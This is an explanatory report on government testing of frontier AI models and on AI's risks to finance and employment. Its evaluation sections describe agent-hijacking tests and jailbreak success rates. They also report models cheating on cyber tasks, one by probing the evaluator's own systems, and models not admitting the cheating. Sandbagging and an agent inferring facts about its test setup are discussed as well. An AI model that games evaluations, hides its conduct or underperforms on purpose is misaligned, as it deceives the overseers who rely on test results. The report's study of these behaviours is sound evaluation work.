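CAISI's best-known evaluation compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

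The most striking finding concerned *agent hijacking*, which CAISI defines as hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, in the hope that the agent will follow them instead of doing its job. CAISI had earlier adapted AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests in which agents work in a simulated office, bank, travel service and chat system. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* lists AgentDojo among the tools for the DeepSeek evaluation. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

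A ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which NIST left out of its summary. The rates could be 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%, and a company choosing a model would respond very differently to each pair. The jailbreak result is clearer. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

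CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. This finding may matter to a ministry that wants to use a chatbot, but it is irrelevant to whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim was broader than the data supported, because CAISI had tested the models of only one foreign company. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out that same week.

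In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals and so has a stake in the argument, objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that outsiders could not check CAISI's private benchmarks. Hartford also said CAISI had failed to distinguish clearly between DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere.

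The first objection is partly wrong, because one of OpenAI's three models, gpt-oss, was open-weight. But the hijacking figure compares DeepSeek only with the American frontier models, so it can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being a cheaper, open model with less safety training. CAISI later tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and none succeeded, although an automated system that kept inventing new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore not typical of every Chinese model. CAISI also published this result even though it favours a Chinese company, which is evidence against the charge that its tests are purely political.

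The cost comparison is also out of date. CAISI reported that one American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. By spring 2026, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

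A single evaluation soon goes out of date, so AISI also tracks the trend in what models can do. It estimates how long each of its narrow cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, called the model's *time horizon*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

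Other researchers have found similar rates. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These studies use much the same method, so they could share its flaws, but they do not depend on AISI's choice of tasks.

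The token budget has a large effect on test results. AISI had capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that raising the cap to 50 million lifts the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year also becomes about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large budget. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months.

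The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain. In May the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had timed human experts on few of those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the low cap. A test that a model always passes is *saturated* and cannot be used to measure how much better the next model is. The published trend figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was testing by September.

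Not everyone agrees that Mythos Preview was a leap. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a largely correct forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software benchmark would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. But because scores cannot exceed 100%, the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting a leap by models already near the top. AISI itself says it is unclear whether the two models mark a one-off break or a new, faster trend.

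Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a different argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 does as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Mythos Preview is less exceptional than it first appeared. But this is not reassuring, because it would mean that two companies had reached the same level within weeks of each other.

Open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and concluded that it trailed the leading American models, but it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight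 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Testing on data that developers have not seen

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes the questions and answers of public benchmarks. A model can then score well from memory. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a test on its own, but has seen the answers to 20% of them. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, for a score of 60%. The score alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that can solve 60% on its own.

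On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, for example, its V4 Pro model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used its own set of benchmarks, which included non-public tests, and put the model about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 74% on a well-known public software benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 81%, but only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language.

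Leaked answers are only one possible reason for the gap. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, and V4 Pro did badly on a public set of hacking challenges. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, as a precaution against choosing tests that make a foreign rival look bad.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses *item response theory*, a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

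p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI converts these into a scale on which every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true, since V4 Pro got 97% on one mathematics test, within three points of GPT-5.5.

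In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out plans for a more general solution, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply original datasets, each with a task to perform on it, and NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so that no one can train on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the tasks. It plans to publish a leaderboard with the scores and their uncertainty. Each data supplier learns how well the leading models do its own work, without running the tests itself.

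AITE began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so AITE does not yet measure abilities such as attacking a network. NIST also warns that a model may not do equally well on other data. NIST plans to expand the platform to hundreds of tests in four phases and to make it secure enough for sensitive but unclassified operational data. An electricity company could then, in principle, supply a realistic task, based on its own systems, that it would never publish online.

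Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing score can decline to take part. Withheld test questions can also leak. CAISI downloads the Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers, but it tests American models through the cloud services that host them, so the questions pass through someone else's servers. Test owners will have to keep replacing old questions, which is expensive when each one takes an expert hours to solve.

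### Scores that are too low or too high

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower without a short prompt from the developer telling the model how to lay out its answer. Software bugs can also stop an agent from finishing a task it could otherwise do, as AISI has noted, and the success rate alone won't reveal the bug.

To catch such errors, CAISI first reproduces some of the developer's published scores, which would expose a badly configured model. AISI now tests at several token budgets and reports how the score changes. If the score has leveled off, more tokens would probably not reveal much more ability, but if it is still rising, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last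 Ones with fewer than 30 million.

Cheating, by contrast, can make a model look more capable than it is. CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved some hacking challenges by looking up the answers on the internet. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested had sometimes broken the rules of a cyber task, for example by attacking the computer running the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

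Asking the models about their cheating was little help, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating was often missing from their written reasoning too. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published evaluations and uses another AI model to flag suspicious runs. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated its published results. However, reviewers can only rule out cheating they recognise, and more capable models may find subtler methods. Removing internet access would prevent some cheating, but it would also take away a tool that real attackers have.

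A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If it hid an ability successfully, its results would look the same as those of a harmless model. To sandbag only during tests, a model would have to recognise them, which is now plausible. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. This shows that agents can find out where they are, but it doesn't show that they change their behaviour as a result. In December 2025 AISI also published an exercise in which it tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

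### From a practice range to a real network

AISI's practice ranges have no defenders and contain deliberately planted weaknesses, so they are easier to attack than most real networks. AISI is building ranges with monitoring, defensive software and real-time responses to intrusions, partly because undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models.

The Hugging Face breach suggests that models with high scores on such tests can also use the tested skills outside the laboratory. It can't show how often they would succeed against a power company, whose equipment and defences are different.

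A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the relevant ability. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial equipment. AISI acknowledged that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, but an official who read only the headline result might have concluded that it was.

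### Classified benchmarks

Some tests have to stay secret because their contents would help an attacker. But secrecy hides mistakes, such as a buggy task or scoring that favours one company's models. These mistakes matter more when a classified result has legal or commercial consequences, as it can for the "covered" models that Executive Order 14409 defines by a secret threshold.

There are partial remedies. An agency can publish its method, margins of error and a few retired questions, and run public benchmarks alongside the secret ones so that outsiders can check at least part of its work. It can fix the list of tests in advance, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, and could let independent specialists with security clearance inspect the tasks. A second government can also take part, as in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This guards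 against technical errors better than against shared political interests, because both governments have reasons to worry about Chinese models. A Chinese company would have more reason to trust a result that a neutral country had reproduced.

### What a result justifies saying

"Pass" and "fail" are confusing words for these tests, because a model that succeeds at a simulated attack has done something officials hoped it could not do. Describing what the model did and under what conditions is clearer.

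One genuine success at an attack is enough to show that a model can do at least that much with the same tools, budget and access, even if its success rate remains uncertain. Evaluators learn much less from a failure. About a month after reporting that Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, although ten attempts are too few to be confident that this increase was real.

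A model's failure on a test can still be evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. In 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, a structured case that a system lacks the skills for a cyberattack. Such a case is strongest when the tasks are easier than a real attack, the testers have tried hard to elicit the model's full ability, and extra tokens no longer improve its results. A model that cannot break into an undefended practice network under those conditions is unlikely to break into a defended one. The conclusion applies only to the model version and tools that the evaluators tested.

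Similarly, if evaluators try 30 jailbreaks on a model and none works, they can say only that the model resists those 30. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems, so resisting every jailbreak on a public list is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker.

None of these tests gives a probability of national harm. In the hypothetical grid attack, an evaluation could justify raising the estimated chance that an intruder gets into the electricity company's network, or moves from there to the control system. The other inputs to the risk estimate would have to come from elsewhere.

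The results may be most useful to governments as a rough timetable. If closed models can take over a weakly defended network today, and open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind, organisations with weak defences should assume they have less than a year before anyone can download a model with that ability and run it without filters. The lag could change, but a company that fixes its old software on that schedule will lose little if the estimate is wrong.

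## How is long-term risk to the economy measured?

Banks are among the organisations that need to fix old software before open-weight models match today's best models. Tests of AI models show roughly how long the banks have, but they can't measure the effect on savers, borrowers and employers if many banks don't finish in time. Officials estimate that effect using surveys, market data, stress tests and models of the whole economy.

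AI could damage an economy in at least four ways. Attackers could disrupt the financial system, AI companies could turn out to be worth much less than their investors and lenders believed, a supplier that many firms share could fail, or employers could replace workers faster than new jobs appear. Central banks have studied the first three a fair amount, but they have studied job losses much less.

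### Cyber disruption of finance

A cyberattack on one bank becomes a wider problem if it stops payments between other firms, or if banks refuse to deal with one another because nobody can tell how far the damage has spread. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about AI. In its summary of the letter, the FSB, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, described cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quoted Bailey's warning that such attacks could undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers".

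The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) contains the most detailed public analysis. One of its indicators is a survey in which 82% of respondents put cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% put it first. The survey measures opinion, and the Bank ran it before developers announced the latest frontier models.

Counts of software flaws are more informative. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually reports fewer than five vulnerabilities a month in its own products, but reported 26 in May 2026, most of which AI models had found. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and passed on 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Somebody has to check the rest, some of which may be false alarms.

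The Bank built three scenarios around the backlog of known but unfixed weaknesses. In the best case, defenders keep the backlog stable, but only through constant extra work. In the middle case, large banks cope, but disruption reaches them through smaller suppliers, shared software, or the energy and telecoms companies they depend on. In the worst case, the backlog rises sharply, and attackers exploit the same weakness at several firms at once. The outcome depends on how much further AI models improve, how soon attackers get them, and how quickly firms adapt.

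An invented example shows why adapting may not be enough. A bank learns of 100 weaknesses a month and fixes 100, so its backlog is stable. AI tools then raise discoveries to 300 a month, and the bank manages to fix 250. It is fixing weaknesses two and a half times as fast as before, but its backlog grows by 600 a year. Fixes can also cause outages. If one in 500 does, a bank that goes from 1,000 fixes a year to 5,000 should expect ten outages a year instead of two, even if nobody attacks it.

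A bank's own AI agents could also cause disruption. In June 2026 the FSB opened a consultation on non-binding "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. According to Reuters (2026), the FSB asks firms in the draft to limit what agents may do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a set amount. It also suggests that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". Reuters also cited a survey in which 52% of financial firms reported using agents, although more than half of those firms were still running pilots.

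A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Under a £10,000 limit, an agent could make 1,000 payments of £9,000 and move £9 million without anyone's approval. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quoted the view of Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that having a human in the loop for all agent actions "is unlikely to be realistic". The FSB's draft is compatible with this view because it asks for approval of only the riskiest actions, but firms would need some other way to catch a large number of small mistakes.

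### Falling AI valuations and debt

AI could also cause a financial crisis by disappointing investors. In its July report, the Bank of England estimated that AI companies account for about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up around half the value of the world's shares. The estimates of AI's share depend on which companies count as AI companies, and the Bank took its list from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds.

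The share prices depend on investors believing that companies can build the data centres, that customers will pay enough to use them, and that investors will keep supplying money until they do. If investors stop believing any of this, borrowing can make the fall in prices bigger. A fund that borrows £4 for every £1 of its own loses all its own money when its shares fall by 20%. Its lenders will usually force it to sell well before that, which pushes prices down further. Borrowing by hedge funds to buy shares rose significantly in the first half of 2026.

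AI companies are borrowing too. The large technology companies that run most of the data centres are known as *hyperscalers*, and the Bank counts five of them: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2025 they accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt in US dollars, the safer kind of company borrowing. By early May 2026 they had issued more than 15% of that year's new debt of this kind. Their share of outstanding debt therefore still looked reassuring after their new borrowing had become a concern. Forecasts of their investment have also risen quickly. In December 2025 analysts expected the five companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and six months later they expected more than $1 trillion.

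Most of this debt also lasts more than ten years, which is a risk for lenders because nobody knows how long the equipment will be useful. So far the loans have mainly paid for buildings, which hold their value better than chips. But a building that can't power or cool the latest chips may lose tenants before the debt is due.

The Bank's next report came out on 26 November. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, and that the Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI developer that then buys its chips. The chip company's sales look like independent evidence of demand, although its own money paid for some of them.

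Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reported that the hyperscalers' total exposure had passed $4 trillion. That figure includes commitments that do not appear as debt in their accounts, such as leases and guarantees. Some guarantees will never cost anything, so the total overstates what the companies will certainly have to pay. But guarantees tend to fall due together, when the firms they cover are in trouble.

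In July, an AI-written entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks Linked to AI* (2026), recorded that no harm had yet occurred. By late November, the risk had been tested on a small scale. Companies in America's Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week before partly recovering, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank of England thought hedge funds had made the swings larger by cutting their borrowing. Major share indices were still down only about 4–6% over three months, and Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that the effects on other markets had been limited. This is mildly reassuring, but a 5% fall provides little evidence about the effects of a 45% fall.

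### How a stress test works

Central banks estimate the effects of a larger fall with a *stress test*. Officials choose a severe but plausible scenario, specify how share prices, interest rates, output and unemployment change in it, and calculate how much each bank would lose. They then check whether each bank has enough *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's does.

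Suppose a bank has £70 billion of capital and £500 billion of risk-adjusted assets, so its capital ratio is 14%. In the scenario, it loses £35 billion on loans and trading and earns £10 billion from its ordinary business. It ends with £45 billion of capital, a ratio of 9%. If the minimum is 7%, it passes with £10 billion to spare.

For its July report, the Bank of England modelled a collapse in AI valuations that begins in the United States. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weak. Together these reduce UK output by 2.2 percentage points. The higher cost of company borrowing accounts for about 50% of that effect and the fall in shares for about 36%. Bank staff found that their 2024 and 2025 stress tests already covered this damage and concluded that UK banks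 could withstand it.

That conclusion assumes that the markets for British and American government debt keep working, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be worse if they did not. The analysis also leaves out the labour market, which the Bank plans to study later. It therefore covers AI that earns too little, but not the losses lenders could face if AI works so well that borrowers lose their jobs. Early in 2026, for instance, new AI models led investors to reconsider the prospects of software companies.

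An ordinary stress test also examines each bank's losses separately, although much of the damage in a crisis comes from firms reacting to one another. For example, a pension fund sells bonds to raise cash, the price falls, and a hedge fund that borrowed against the same bonds has to sell too. The Bank is running an exercise on how stress would spread through private markets, where funds rather than banks do much of the lending. This exercise may be a better guide to AI debt, because lending by funds, known as private credit, increasingly goes to AI investment. The OECD estimates that AI's share of private credit was 34% in 2025, up from 9% a year earlier.

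A stress test, like the invented blackout model, shows what would happen if a scenario occurred but not how likely it is. Regulators still base decisions on the results. On the day of its November warning, the Bank proposed cutting capital requirements for UK lenders by another 0.3 percentage points, which Business Standard reported would free about £100 billion for lending. For the bank in the example, 0.3 points is £1.5 billion of its £10 billion margin. The bank can afford that reduction if the scenario is about right, but it would have less protection against anything the scenario omits.

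### Shared providers and shared models

Banks can reduce most of their risks by spreading them, but not if they all rely on the same supplier. Suppose each of ten banks has a 2% chance of being offline on a given payday. The table shows how the risk changes if the banks run their own systems, split between two providers, or all use one.

| Arrangement | At least one bank offline | All ten offline |
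|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 18% | About 1 in 100 million billion |
| Two providers, five banks each | 4% | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |
| One provider | 2% | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

On average, 0.2 banks are offline in all three cases, so a regulator who looked only at each bank's reliability would see no difference. Bad paydays are less frequent with a single provider, but when one happens, customers can't switch to a working bank, and other banks can't make the payments instead.

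A large provider may well be more reliable than a small bank's own computers. If its chance of failure were 0.5% instead of 2%, each bank would be right to choose it, but the chance of losing all ten at once would still be 1 in 200. Banks with separate systems are never fully independent, because they may share a power supply or, as the PHP flaws showed, a programming language. The true chance of ten separate systems failing together is therefore much higher than the figure in the table, though still far below 2%.

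To measure the risk, officials need to know which firms depend on which suppliers, how long switching would take, and whether a firm could keep a basic service running in the meantime. According to Milliken and Seers, the November report cited recent failures of Microsoft and Google cloud services as a reason for banks not to rely on a single provider of critical software. In July the Bank had noted that banks might also come to depend on a handful of AI developers for their cyber defences, in which case a step that lowers the first of the four risks would raise the third.

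Several banks might also use agents that run on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee modelled this problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They first calculate the expected harm from a single agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the number of people or systems it reaches, much as a bank calculates expected losses on a loan.

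They then consider a fleet of agents built on one model. A standard formula from statistics illustrates their main point. If *N* agents are equally risky and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, then the variance of their average loss is

σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*) / *N*],

where σ² is the variance for one agent. As *N* grows, the second term disappears and the first remains. With no correlation, 1,000 agents would reduce the typical swing in average losses to about 3% of a single agent's. With a correlation of 0.2, the swing never falls below about 45%, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for the average loss in the worst cases, and conclude that adding agents can't remove a fault in the model they share.

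Dividing the fleet into separate groups can stop an infection from spreading between agents, but it doesn't remove the fault they all share. A shared model also attracts attackers, because one successful method works on every firm that uses it. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, and argue that monitoring can't replace this.

The argument about monitoring is weaker because it rests on the assumption that nobody can review an irreversible action in time to stop it, which almost guarantees the conclusion that only prevention works. The assumption holds for some actions, such as publishing customers' data, but not for many in finance, where a bank can delay a large payment for an hour or reverse a trade. The parameters are illustrative, so the model can show why a common fault matters but not how large the risk is for actual banks. The argument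 about correlation does not depend on those parameters, and it is strong enough to justify asking banks which models they use.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The most prominent recent estimate of job losses came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued as it did before the pandemic.

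The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to 2026, which gave 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million, leaving 1.5 million "missing" jobs. About 700,000 of these were lost since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that the trend projected but that were never created.

The estimate is therefore sensitive to the choice of trend. Lowering the expected growth rate by a quarter of a percentage point in each of the seven years since 2019 would shrink the shortfall by nearly 600,000 jobs, and lowering it by two-thirds of a point would eliminate the shortfall. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reported in February that office jobs were 2.3 million below the 2010 to 2019 trend. That estimate may define office jobs differently, but its trend also starts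 after the 2008 financial crisis, so it includes the recovery without the crash.

Even a perfect estimate of the gap would not show what caused it. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Quartz (2026) argued for the second, saying that near-zero interest rates from March 2020 led to a surge in white-collar hiring that could not last. The timing fits this explanation at least as well as it fits AI. White-collar employment was already falling in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and AI agents could do very little office work. AI could still explain a growing part of the gap since then.

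Unemployment figures are also inconclusive. Black Enterprise's *Workers Without College Degrees Are Thriving In A Tough Job Market* (2026) reported that unemployment among American graduates aged 25 to 54 averaged 2.7% in the year to July, compared with 4.7% for people with only a high school education. But young graduates are doing badly compared with young graduates in the past. AI may be one reason, and another is that more graduates are competing for the same jobs.

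The study suggests that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. This would explain why unemployment is low, but it would also make the harm difficult to count. Someone who loses a job is counted in layoff figures and may claim benefits, but a graduate whom a firm would have hired if AI did not exist does not know that the job might have existed.

Data on job advertisements allow a rough comparison between industries. In those that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3–8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while in the wider economy it hardly changed. This is better evidence than the trend line because interest rates affect every industry. It isn't conclusive, because some of the industries that use the most AI, such as software, may also be the ones that hired too many people in 2021.

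Researchers can ask employers directly why they cut jobs. In *The Barrel-Shaped Workforce*, Garrett cited a poll of 1,001 British businesses in which 36% had cut entry-level roles in the past year. Around six in ten of the largest employers said AI and automation had reduced the number of jobs available. But managers may prefer to attribute cuts to new technology rather than admit that sales are weak.

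The study's backers also have interests in the subject. RAISE US started with more than $500 million for training and education, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). A retraining charity has a reason to stress the problem, while AI companies might prefer to emphasize adaptation over mass unemployment. It isn't obvious which way these interests would push the estimate, if they affected it at all.

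### Modelling a spiral of job losses

Forecasts of mass unemployment usually depend on a feedback effect. One firm that replaces its staff with AI saves money, but if thousands do, their former employees spend less, other firms sell less, and those firms look for savings too. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models this effect and describes the model as "a stress test, not a forecast".

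The main equation describes how *s*, the share of national income that goes to workers, changes over time:

d*s*/d*t* = −*d* × *f* − *β* × *π* + *ρ*.

The first term, direct replacement, multiplies *d*, the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated, by *f*, the strength of AI's direct effect. The second term is the feedback, where *π* is how far sales fall short of what firms expected and *β* is how strongly firms respond by automating more. The last term, *ρ*, is the rate at which new kinds of work appear.

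The model has three possible outcomes, depending on these values. New work can appear fast enough to offset the losses, workers' share can decline and then settle at a lower level, or the feedback can make the decline accelerate. A simpler calculation shows the difference between the last two. If every £100 of lost wages leads other firms to cut another £50, which leads to another £25 and so on, the total loss is £200. If every £100 leads to another £90, the total is £1,000. If it leads to more than £100, the losses keep growing until something else changes.

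Chen also describes how the damage could reach the financial system. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can perform. Lenders have assumed that this group's incomes are stable, so job losses in the group could spread to the $13 trillion mortgage market. The Bank of England left this link for later work.

The results depend heavily on Chen's assumptions. Chen assumes that AI capabilities grow exponentially and that progress in AI adds new work at a diminishing rate, which favours pessimistic outcomes. The feedback term depends on firms being surprised by weak sales, so it should fade once they learn to expect them. In the worst case, workers' share of income falls to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own estimate that firms will eventually automate only about half of all tasks. As printed, the formula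 in the main text's short proof implies that faster replacement makes the model more stable, but the paper concludes the opposite, so the exact threshold for a crisis is unreliable. The worst case also assumes that governments do nothing, although in a slump a central bank would normally cut interest rates and a finance ministry would spend more or cut taxes.

The model is still useful as a list of things to measure. Chen distinguishes layoffs, lower wages and hiring freezes, which appear in different data, and argues that hiring freezes will probably come first and be the hardest to see. The paper also makes eleven predictions and specifies what would show each to be wrong, which few models of AI catastrophe do.

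### Better official data

Governments have started to fill some of the gaps. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would direct the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions on AI use and adoption to federal surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps what existing federal surveys can contribute. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* notes that standard data also don't fully capture the new jobs a technology creates. If statisticians count lost jobs more completely than new ones, the net effect on employment will look worse than it is.

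Surveys would help most if researchers could link each firm's answers to its payroll. Suppose firms that adopted AI cut their junior staff by 6% over two years, while similar firms that did not adopt it cut theirs by 4%. Interest rates affected both groups, so the 2-point difference is a better estimate of AI's effect than the full 6%. Similar firms are hard to find, though. A company in trouble may adopt AI because it already planned to cut staff, and a fast-growing one may adopt it because it can't hire quickly enough. Even a good comparison would miss jobs lost at firms without AI when their customers switch to firms that have it.

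In the UK, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year for research into how AI will reshape jobs and industry. It promised an additional £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, a government-backed body that studies AI's effects on productivity, growth, jobs and living standards. The two sums may overlap. The same package gave far more to AISI and to protection against biological threats. Laboratories cost more than surveys, so the difference does not directly measure priorities, but it will probably leave Britain knowing more about the capabilities of AI models than about their effects on employment.

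### Why technical standards seldom cover the total

A technical standard for AI normally applies to a product or to the organisation that makes or uses it. If 10,000 firms buy an AI accounting assistant that is accurate, secure and unbiased, and each then hires two fewer trainees, the product passes every test but there are 20,000 fewer trainee jobs. Changing the software would not prevent this loss, because it happens when the software does what its buyers wanted.

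Financial harm can arise in the same way. A trading agent that sells whenever prices fall by 5% limits one bank's losses, but if fifty banks use the same rule, the first fall causes them all to sell, which pushes prices down further. As in the example of the five electricity companies that share an AI system, inspectors who examined each bank separately would miss this. The developer might not see the danger either, since it does not know how its customers have set up their agents or what their competitors are doing.

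Many economists would say that harm to the economy as a whole should be addressed through fiscal, labour and financial policy, not AI standards. Irwin and Brown reported that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. The Mint opinion article *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* recommends scenario planning and more money for community colleges. Financial regulators can make banks hold more capital if AI debt becomes too risky, without having to judge any AI model.

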